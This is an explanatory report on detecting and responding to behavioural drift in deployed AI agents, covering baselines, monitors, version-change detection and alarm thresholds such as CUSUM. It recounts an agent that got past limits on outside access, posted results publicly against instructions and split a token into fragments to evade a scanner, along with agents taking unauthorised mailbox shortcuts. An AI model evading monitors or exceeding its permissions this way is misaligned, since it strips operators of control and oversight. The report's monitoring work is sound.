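# Resets, task simplification and human review as responses to behavioural drift in deployed AI systems

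## What counts as behavioural drift, and what responses are available?

Behavioural drift is a sustained departure of an AI system's behaviour from a stated baseline, which is a record of how the system behaved earlier. A chatbot that stops obeying its instructions late in a conversation has drifted, and so has a product that writes worse code in April than it did in February. Operators' responses range from noting the change in a log to withdrawing the model, and most of them will sometimes interrupt a system that was doing nothing wrong. Different writers use "drift" for quite different things, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the common terminology as "nascent".

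### A coding agent with one rule

An operator asks a coding agent to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages.) During hours of work, the agent reads a file containing the rules of a public contest on the same problem, in which entrants submit on GitHub, where anyone can look. After many steps, the agent starts trying to submit there.

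OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent about an hour getting past the limits on outside access, then posted its results publicly against instructions.

A session is a continuous run with a single working history, and here it covers everything from the operator's request to the public post. The context is the text available to the model when it produces its next output: the request, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and its own earlier outputs. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's steps. A monitor is software, often another model, that scores those steps and can raise an alarm. A trigger is the rule that turns the scores into an intervention. A false alarm is an alarm raised over acceptable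 behaviour, and a miss is unacceptable behaviour that raises no alarm.

Whether the public post counts as drift depends on the baseline. OpenAI reports that its earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission, so the behaviour had clearly changed from those models. It is harder to say whether it changed from the same agent's first steps, because the agent may have intended to use GitHub from the moment it read the contest rules. If the agent had instead sent its first several progress reports to Slack, as told, and tried GitHub only after hundreds of steps, that would be drift within a session, with the early reports as the baseline.

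Researchers often take the baseline from the start of a session. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of the first four turns of a conversation, and *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a simulation study, uses the first 20 interactions. The weakness of this method is that any problem already present at the start becomes part of the baseline.

This is a real worry. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks that each contained a useful but unauthorised shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve the draft of an email. The models that completed the most tasks took a shortcut in 43 to 61% of runs, and the commonest breach was collecting too much data early on. The tasks were a stress test built around temptation, so the rates say little about ordinary use. But a baseline drawn from those first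 steps would have recorded the breach as normal. (Cao and colleagues count a single unauthorised action at any step as drift, which is looser than the definition above.)

### Three kinds of drift

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a taxonomy of failures in deployed systems, groups three causes under model drift: an unannounced update by the provider, a shift in what users send, and a context that fills up. These can look identical to an operator, since the outputs get worse although nobody has changed the code, but they call for different responses.

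One form of drift is decline within a session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. At the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. One model, Mistral Large 3, followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, yet it included the incident number every time. Another, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point in the session. The formatting rules stand in for security rules, and Gamage leaves open whether compliance with security rules declines at the same rate. If it does, the Slack-only rule is vulnerable, because in effect it forbids posting anywhere else.

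*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a similar failure in web agents, which stop enforcing conditions such as "use main branch" as a task goes on. Suitable responses act on the context or the task, by restating the rule, clearing the history, giving the agent less to do, or enforcing the rule outside the prompt. Replacing the model for every user would make little sense as a first response when a fresh session starts out fine.

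Change across versions or weeks is a different problem, and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) need not change for it to occur. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a spring of complaints about its coding agent in 2026 to three product changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, until a fix on April 10.
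- On April 16 it added an instruction to write less. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests. The account comes from the company that made the mistakes, but it is unusually specific.

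Restoring the earlier version or setting is the appropriate response. Restarting a session would not have undone the first or third change, since every new session began with them in place. It would probably have helped with the second, until the new session also sat idle for an hour. For operators who rent a model from a provider, a new release also makes the old baseline useless. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the operator suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one before letting the agent resume work. That is safe but rather burdensome if providers release models every few weeks.

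The last kind is a change in users' inputs while the model stays the same. Suppose the team starts giving its coding agent many more problems from public contests whose rulebooks call for public submission. The agent will post publicly more often, even though its tendency to follow such rulebooks is unchanged. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes this data drift, a change in the mix of inputs, from concept drift, a change in which output is correct for a given input. An example of concept drift would be if the company decided to publish everything, so that an agent that kept posting only to Slack would be wrong even though it had not changed.

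A reset does not help when the inputs have changed, because the same model still receives the new inputs, and an older version may handle them no better. The operator has to rewrite the instructions, narrow the range of tasks the agent accepts, or send unfamiliar requests to a person while building new tests. Those tests need known correct answers, but Rao and colleagues note that after deployment these often arrive late or never.

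A fixed set of test requests, run in fresh sessions, helps to tell the cases apart. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple statistic for two consecutive versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. $D$ is the share of requests for which the two versions produce different types of outcome. A high value suggests that the drift came from a version change. A value near zero makes session length or the inputs a more likely cause, but it doesn't rule out the version, because $D$ doesn't count cases where the new version still answers a request but answers it worse. It would probably have missed most of what Claude Code's users complained about.

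### Why fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour

A model's behaviour can change during a session even if its weights stay fixed, because its input keeps changing. At step $t$, a model with weights $\theta$ draws its output $o_t$ from the distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context. The next context, $c_{t+1}$, consists of $c_t$, $o_t$ and whatever the tools or the user sent back. The weights are the same at step 400 as at step 1, but the context is much longer and mostly unrelated to any rule stated near the top. Such a rule may therefore not influence both outputs equally.

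*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of drift. It tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. It found significant drift within eight rounds. In the LLaMA2 conversations, the tested copy began to adopt the other copy's instructions.

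Li and colleagues also studied attention, the set of weights with which a model combines earlier pieces of text when it computes the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, they measured the share of attention that fell on the system prompt. This share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. They suggested that this decay might cause drift, but said they had shown only that the two occurred together.

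In newer data from Gamage, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. Some trials also loaded 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools into the context. When Gamage replaced these with neutral padding of similar length in two models, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100% of the harm they did. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention, but the experiment measured compliance, not attention. Context length alone probably doesn't explain drift, since the content also seems to matter a good deal.

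Drift may come from the model's own mistakes in its context history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors in the history lead to further errors, and that keeping only the most recent turns improved performance on a task where the model needed nothing from the older ones. Past errors may have less effect in current systems, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the effect disappears when the model reasons at length before answering. Pressure from the environment may also cause drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that violations of system-prompt rules tended to rise over time, particularly when comments in the agent's environment argued against the rule.

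Models often break rules they can still restate, so forgetting explains less behavioural drift than one might expect. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a standing rule, continued the conversation, and then split it into two copies. They asked the model to restate the rule in one copy and gave it a task to which the rule applied in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule it had broken. An agent could therefore answer "only Slack" when its operator asks where it may post, and then post on GitHub.

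The same study also gives reason not to assume that drift is everywhere. The average share of fully successful answers was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so most of the failures that Zhu and Yuan counted were not a decline from good early behaviour. One model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, produced more than half of all failures (its overall score was 62.4%), while DeepSeek-v4-Flash had none.

### The responses, from least to most interruption

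- Log only: the operator records the alarm and leaves the session alone, which costs no work but lets any harm continue until someone reads the log.
- Remind: software puts the instruction, or a pointer to it, back into the context, at the cost of some extra text and with the rest of the history still in place.
- Simplify or restrict: the operator gives the agent a smaller or clearer task, or removes tools and permissions, and loses whatever the agent could have done with them.
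- Undo a step (a step rollback): software reverses the latest action and lets the agent try again, which costs a second attempt and works only if the action is reversible.
- Reset: software removes or rebuilds the context so that the model continues without the earlier history, and useful findings can disappear along with the bad influence.
- Pause for a person: the run stops until a reviewer has examined the flagged behaviour and decided whether it may continue, which costs waiting time and the reviewer's attention.
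- End the session: the agent takes no further steps, and unfinished work is lost.
- Roll back or withdraw the model: every user gets an earlier version or none at all, including the users whose sessions were going well.

These responses are ordered by how much they interrupt work, not by how effective they are. A reminder can fail where a reset works. Telling the model to ignore the earlier conversation (a verbal reset) is a kind of reminder, because the history stays in the context. Operators can also combine responses. After its incident, OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, then restored limited access with a monitor that could pause a session and let the user resume it after a false alarm.

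Some drawbacks of these responses are easy to underestimate. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but too late to stop other contestants from seeing the method and using it. Anthropic's bug in effect caused a partial reset on every turn. It deleted the text that recorded the agent's reasons for its actions, so users saw repetition and odd choices of tools.

An advantage of restrictions is that they need not depend on the model's context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues that later context can weaken a rule stated only in the prompt, even with a stronger model. Its system therefore stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the robot arm's route before the arm moves. The equivalent for the coding agent would be access to Slack but not GitHub. OpenAI's model got past a broadly similar barrier, so the value of a restriction depends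 on how well it is enforced.

### Two tests for any response

Responses can be judged first by how much harm they prevent and second by how much acceptable work they stop. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators or miss the failures that matter. To make the comparison concrete, evaluators can measure the recovery rate, which is the share of runs that would have failed but succeed because of an intervention, and the disruption rate, which is the share that would have succeeded but fail because of it.

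Suppose 10 of 100 runs would fail if left alone. If an intervention rescues 6 of those 10 but causes 9 of the other 90 to fail, the operator gets 87 successes instead of the 90 they would have had without it.

Operators need to consider how serious the failures are as well as how many runs fail. Partnership on AI ties the need for real-time detection to the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how much the agent's design enables it to do. Many operators would accept 9 spoiled runs that only need restarting if this stopped 6 others from each publishing confidential results. If the agent only drafts meeting notes, they should probably not intervene.

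## What does a monitor compare with the baseline?

An intervention will help more runs than it harms only if its monitor can distinguish drift from ordinary variation. This depends on which past behaviour the operator uses as the baseline and on what the monitor measures. A poor choice of either can completely hide a large change.

### Three ways to build a baseline

The simplest baseline is a record of behaviour at launch that never changes. It preserves the total distance the system has moved, but it also counts changes that nobody minds, such as new kinds of task or new tools. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it picks each tool and how often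 it passes a request to a person. They should then update the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. (AWS sells the monitoring service that the page recommends.)

A monitor that uses a rolling baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose a system's quality score starts at 100 and falls 1% a week, and the operator compares each week's score with the average of the previous four weeks.

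| Weeks since launch | Quality | Rolling baseline | Measured gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 26 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 2.5% | 23.0% |
| 52 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 2.5% | 40.7% |

The gap never grows, because the baseline falls as fast as the quality does. An alarm set at 5% would not go off all year, but with a fixed baseline it would go off in week 6. For a steady decline of $d$ per week and a baseline of $w$ weeks, the measured gap is about $d(w+1)/2$, so shorter baselines hide more of the decline. With a one-week baseline, the gap in this example would be only 1%. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's claim that anomaly detection catches gradual shifts. A simple remedy is to keep the launch record as a second baseline and have a person decide whether any large gap from it is a change the operator wanted.

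A baseline from the start of each session adapts to the user and the task, but it includes any fault already present in the opening turns, such as one introduced by a new version. Two of the three changes that degraded Claude Code applied from the first turn of every new session, so comparing later turns with the opening ones would not have revealed them. Agents also change what they do for good reasons as a task proceeds. A coding agent usually reads files before it edits them, so its later tool use will differ from its first 20 steps even in a good run.

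Any baseline needs an allowance for noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) points out that without measuring how much outputs vary when the same prompt is repeated, nobody can judge whether an intervention reduced the variation or the apparent reduction was just noise. The amount of noise depends on the measure. Exact wording can change from run to run, but when Cao and colleagues ran their tests of unauthorised shortcuts four times, the standard deviation of the violation rate was below two percentage points for every model. Tasks that produced a violation at least once did so in about 83 to 86% of runs on average.

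### What each signal can and cannot show

**Output statistics** can be computed from the system's text alone. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of a model's output at different times and compares features such as word count, the proportion of words longer than six characters, and perplexity (how surprising another model finds the text). It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test can show that the writing has changed, but not whether the answers are still correct or permitted. For example, it could miss an agent that starts posting to GitHub instead of Slack but writes in the same style. Other monitors track entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next word, which usually requires the model's probabilities as well as its text.

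**Similarity to example texts** also needs no access to the model's internals. Someone writes examples of good and bad behaviour, and software measures how close a new text is to each. This method can recognise paraphrases but is likely to miss anything the examples don't cover.

**A judge model** reads the output and rates it against written criteria, as in the persona study by Leins and colleagues. It can assess meaning, but it requires an extra model call and makes some errors of its own. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.6% agreement between a judge of harmful answers and a human evaluator on 200 samples. That is decent, but the judge can drift too. If its provider updates it, the ratings may change even though the monitored system has stayed the same. A judge that sees only the final answer will also miss the steps an agent took to reach it.

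**Tool-use patterns** come from logs of the agent's actions, so the operator needs access to the platform the agent runs on. These logs show changes that may not appear in the final text, such as a rise in failed commands or a switch to a less capable tool. They are poor evidence of the agent's purpose, because an agent that searches a manager's mailbox without authorisation may call the same email tool, at the same rate, as one that searches the mailbox it was meant to use. Cao and colleagues therefore score the data an agent accesses separately from its choice of tool, the scope of its actions and their timing.

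**Review of the whole trajectory** addresses harm spread over many steps. At OpenAI, a scanner blocked an agent that was trying to retrieve other entrants' private solutions, because the scanner detected an authentication token. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran. A check on single actions could pass each of those steps. OpenAI's replacement monitor reviews the entire trajectory. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", though OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran.

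Reviewers do better when they can see the completed record. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) compared its own monitor, which had to decide after each step, with four earlier ones. Among those that read the record as unstructured text, the strongest was given the completed record, and the study attributes its strength to this. A reviewer's score on finished trajectories may therefore overstate how well it would do while there was still time to stop the agent.

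**Activations**, the internal numbers a model computes as it produces each word, are available only to someone who runs the model. Lu and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, recorded activations in three open-weight models while each played hundreds of characters, and again while it answered as its normal self. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, which they used to track how far a model had moved from its usual character. After a role-playing first turn, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon characters were at a similar distance from the normal assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't show whether a departure matters.

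### Nautilus Compass

Nautilus Compass, a plugin for Claude Code, applies the example-text method to coding agents whose weights the user cannot see. It runs each time the user submits a prompt (Wang, 2026).

1. A developer writes short sentences called anchors. A positive anchor describes good practice, such as checking a deployment by loading the live address. A negative anchor describes a mistake, such as putting a secret key directly into a file. The tested set has 25 positive and 35 negative anchors.
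2. An embedding model turns the prompt and each anchor into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity between the prompt and each anchor. The result approaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
4. It takes a weighted mean of the three best matches among the positive anchors, and another among the negative ones. This is the weighted top-k mean, with k = 3.
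5. It subtracts the negative score from the positive one and assigns the result to one of three bands.

In symbols, for a prompt $q$, an embedding function $e$ and anchor weights $w_a$:

$$s^{\pm}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in \mathrm{top}_3(A^{\pm})} w_a \cos(e(q), e(a))}{\sum_{a \in \mathrm{top}_3(A^{\pm})} w_a}, \qquad \mathrm{drift}(q) = s^{+}(q) - s^{-}(q)$$

A higher drift score is better, despite the name. A prompt counts as aligned if it scores above 0.05 and as a deviation if it scores below −0.032, and scores in between are neutral. When a prompt counts as a deviation, the plugin adds an alert to the model's context, quoting the matching anchors. For example, if the best positive matches are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42 and the best negative ones are 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49, all with equal weights, the score is 0.46 − 0.51 = −0.05, which is a deviation.

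Wang chose three anchors because averaging all the anchors blurs their meaning, while relying on only the closest one lets a chance match set off an alarm. The final rules partly reintroduce the second problem, since any single negative match of 0.538 or more also triggers an alert.

Users can mark alerts as right or wrong. When a user marks an alert as wrong, the software multiplies the weight of the responsible anchor by 0.7 and adds the prompt that caused the alert as a new positive anchor. This is a kind of rolling baseline, and a user who habitually dismisses alerts could cause the monitor to stop flagging the behaviour it was meant to catch. As a safeguard, the software tests each update and accepts it only if accuracy improves.

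The main test used 100 synthetic prompts, half labelled aligned and half deviation. Wang reports AUC, the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen deviation as worse than a randomly chosen aligned prompt (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With anchors written as abstract maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUC was 0.51. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 0.79. The top-three mean added almost nothing, but using a multilingual embedding model raised the AUC to 0.84. Wang then looked at the prompts the monitor had got wrong, added ten rephrased examples of them to the negative anchors, and reached 0.92 on the same 100 prompts.

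That last step contaminates the test, as Wang acknowledges. The alarm thresholds also came from these prompts. The scores are better read as evidence that careful wording of the anchors matters a lot, since a version with generic keywords scored only 0.75. In the abstract, Wang claims an AUC of 0.83 on a separate set of prompts from real Claude Code sessions, labelled by another model. In the body of the paper, Wang describes how the set was built but says the results are still to follow, so the 0.83 deserves little weight for now.

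A more basic problem is that Nautilus Compass scores what the user writes rather than what the model does, so it most directly measures change in the inputs. It may raise an alarm when a user asks the agent to put a secret key in a file, even if the agent refuses. The score can also stay in the aligned band when the agent answers an innocent question by inventing a test result.

Prompts carry some information about the response that follows. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages per model, taken from simulated conversations, to predict the model's next position on the Assistant Axis. The messages accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. So a prompt can help predict whether the next reply will be out of character, but it is poor evidence that the model has been drifting.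 The results only weakly support Nautilus Compass's approach, because they concern persona and the models barely left their normal range in coding conversations, the kind it monitors.

Wang also tested whether the alerts improve behaviour. Six models each answered 20 deviation prompts with and without an alert, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.830 without the alert to 0.840 with it, which is not statistically significant. Resistance to fabricated history improved from 0.800 to 0.871 (p < 0.05). However, this was one of four behaviours tested, and if the tests were independent, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one such result by luck. Refusal of destructive actions fell slightly, but not significantly. Wang suggests that quoting a destructive command in the alert may make some models less likely to refuse it.

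### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines many signals into one number, for systems in which several agents work together. It has 12 dimensions in four groups:

- Response consistency (weight 0.30): the similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs, the stability of the reasoning steps, and how well stated confidence matches accuracy.
- Tool use (0.25): which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what settings.
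- Coordination between agents (0.25): how often they agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each keeps to its role.
- Behavioural boundaries (0.20): the variability of response length, the appearance of new kinds of error, and how often a person has to step in.

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. If $\bar{C}$, $\bar{T}$, $\bar{I}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages of the three dimensions in each group, then at time $t$

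$$\mathrm{ASI}_t = 0.30\,\bar{C}_t + 0.25\,\bar{T}_t + 0.25\,\bar{I}_t + 0.20\,\bar{B}_t$$

The software computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline. It raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The weighted average can hide a severe change in one area. If tool use became completely unlike the baseline and everything else still matched it perfectly, the index would be 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. If people had to correct every interaction, that dimension alone would lower the index by less than 0.07. The alarm may also come late. If the windows do not overlap, three of them take 150 interactions, while the median workflow in Rath's simulation lasted 127. An operator using the index would do well to set separate alarms for the dimensions that matter most.

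All the evidence for the index comes from simulation and theory. Rath modelled 847 workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, and derived the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters. In the model, task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures follow from assumptions about how agents degrade, so they are not observations, even though they have p-values attached. The paper's limitations section mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, which a reader could easily mistake for field data. The dimensions are a useful list of things to log, but there is no evidence yet that 0.75 is a sensible threshold for a real system.

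### Fixed prompts for changes between versions

To check for drift across versions, an operator can send the same test prompts to each version, so that changes in what users ask don't affect the comparison. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators first define the breakage they cannot accept, then group test prompts by risk and run each prompt several times. They compare each group's results with the limits they set, and respond to a breach by revising prompts, using a fallback or testing again. Without grouping, an improvement in harmless chat could offset a decline in, say, refusals to disclose personal data. Operators can also use the same prompts to calculate the *RADE* statistic, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes. If it is above zero, someone should inspect the requests that changed, since the update may have corrected earlier mistakes rather than introduced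 new ones.

Operators who rent a model may not know there is a new version to test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) for more than four months. They requested one token of output, roughly a word or part of one, and the log probabilities the model assigned to its most likely choices. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of adjacent blocks of 24 samples. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

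The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed any change. Two did not reply to the researchers' questions, and two said they could not share details. Because the method compares adjacent blocks, its baseline rolls forward, which suits sudden replacements but could miss a gradual one. Monitoring one endpoint costs an estimated $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the method needs.

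A follow-up method needs only the output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are practically tied. The model still alternates between the two words when random sampling is set to its minimum, and even a tiny change to its weights tends to break the tie. The researchers took 50 reference samples for each of up to five prompts per endpoint, then three new samples a day for 23 days. An unchanged model that alternates evenly will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so they averaged across prompts and counted only shifts lasting at least four days.

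Eight of the 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of these changes. On January 29, the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, newer model. An operator who relied on that endpoint would have had good reason to rebuild the baseline that day.

Both methods detect change, whether or not the system has got worse. One change flagged in the 2025 study was probably a superficial alteration to how the provider converted tokens into text. An alert is therefore best treated as a reason to run the fuller set of test prompts. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. About one test sample in six would have hit such a fault, which may be too few to trigger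 a rule that looks for large, lasting shifts.

Tests sent directly to a model also bypass the product around it. To catch the changes that degraded Claude Code, an operator would have had to run fixed tasks through Claude Code itself. To catch the bug in idle sessions, the operator would also have had to leave one of those tasks idle for an hour before continuing it.

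## How should an alarm threshold be set, and how many alarms will be false?

A monitor usually produces a score, and the operator has to decide how bad a score must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more drift but interrupts more acceptable work. Unacceptable actions are rare in most deployments, so even a monitor that wrongly flags well under 1% of acceptable actions can produce mostly false alarms.

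### A single threshold

Measures are easier to compare when they are standardised. If a measure $x$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the baseline, then $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$ is its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. Suppose that higher scores are worse, that acceptable behaviour gives normally distributed scores with mean 0, and that drift moves the mean to 2. The operator raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold.

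| Threshold | Acceptable scores that raise an alarm | Drifted scores that raise none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold gets rid of both errors. The right compromise depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the flagged behaviour is bad, $C_M$ the cost of letting bad behaviour through, and $C_F$ the cost of intervening when nothing was wrong. If the intervention would prevent the harm, it has the lower expected cost when

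$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a mistaken block wastes five minutes and a bad action takes eight hours to repair, the operator should block an action whenever the probability $p$ that it is bad is above about 1%. Withdrawing the model from every user disrupts far more work, so it should require a much higher probability. It therefore makes sense to give one monitor several thresholds, with a low one for logging and higher ones for anything that stops work.

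Operators who check scores continuously also need to know how often to expect false alarms. Statisticians measure this with the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, puts it at 370 when scores have not drifted and the alarm is set at three standard deviations from the average in either direction. This rule is slow to detect small changes. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, each new score has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so the alarm takes about 44 observations on average.

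### Adding up small departures

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small changes faster because it carries evidence over from one observation to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It starts at $S_0 = 0$ and updates after each score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. A score adds to the sum only if it is worse than the baseline by more than the allowance of $k$ standard deviations. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good behaviour cannot offset later drift.

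For example, a coding agent might normally have 10 failed commands per 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 3. The operator sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Block of 100 steps | Failed commands | $z_t$ | $S_{t-1} + z_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
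| 5 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 2.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 13 | 1 | 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 16 | 2 | 4.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No single block would have set off an alarm at three standard deviations, which would require at least 20 failed commands.

For these settings, SigmaXL gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms and 10.4 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, both better than the simple threshold. The 465 is for a two-sided chart, which runs a second sum to detect shifts in the opposite direction. An operator who only wants to detect a rise in failures needs only the sum above, which gives a false alarm about once in 930 observations, with almost the same detection time.

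The best $k$ is half the shift the operator wants to catch. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), course slides from the University of the Aegean, this choice detects that shift fastest among all charts with the same false-alarm rate. A larger $k$ makes the chart less sensitive to small changes, which may be useful when those changes don't matter.

CUSUM also suits gradual drift if the baseline stays fixed. In the earlier example of a system that loses 1% of its quality each week, suppose the weekly scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring random variation, CUSUM would raise an alarm in week 10 and the three-standard-deviation threshold in week 17.

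Starting the sum above zero, known as a head start, makes the chart more sensitive at the beginning. In SigmaXL's figures, it cuts the detection time from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and shortens the interval between false alarms from 465 observations to 430. This seems worthwhile just after a version change or a reset, when a problem is more likely to be present from the first step.

### Why sessions produce more false alarms than the textbook figures

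*Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides standard software to calculate run lengths for normally distributed, independent data. Data from language-model sessions are usually neither normally distributed nor independent. Counts of rule violations are mostly zeros with occasional bursts, and judge models often give scores on a coarse scale.

Dependence between observations is probably the bigger problem. One missing software package can make an agent's commands fail for hundreds of steps, even though the agent has not drifted. Four blocks in a row with $z = 2$ would raise the sum from 0 to 6 and set off the alarm. If scores were independent and normal, four in a row at that level or worse would have a probability of about 1 in 3.7 million, but in a real session a single missing package could cause all four.

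The published run lengths also assume that the baseline mean and standard deviation are known, which SigmaXL concedes is unlikely in practice. Rath's Agent Stability Index uses a baseline of only 20 interactions. A sample that small has about a one in six chance of underestimating the mean by at least 0.22 standard deviations. An underestimate of 0.22 standard deviations would raise the false alarm rate on the one-sided chart from about one in every 930 observations to about one in every 170.

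Even if a chart met every assumption, an operator with 1,000 sessions a day and 100 scores per session should expect around 100 false alarms daily. A safer way to choose $h$ is to replay sessions that people have already judged acceptable, then raise $h$ until the number of alarms is tolerable. The replay should include long sessions and sessions with broken tools, because these make the textbook calculation unreliable.

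### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common bad actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 83% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of good ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 83 of them. It also flags about 400 of the 99,900 good ones.

$$\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.83}{0.001 \times 0.83 + 0.999 \times 0.004} \approx 0.17$$

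About 17% of the alarms are real, so a person who reviews them all will see nearly five false alarms for each real one. If 1 action in 100 were bad, 68% of the alarms would be real, and if 1 in 10,000 were bad, only 2% would be. Operators rarely know how common bad actions are in their own deployment, because they discover most of them through the monitor itself.

A 17% share can still justify an automatic block. It is far above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, where a mistaken block wasted only five minutes. The justification seems much weaker if each alarm ends a long session or takes up a reviewer's time.

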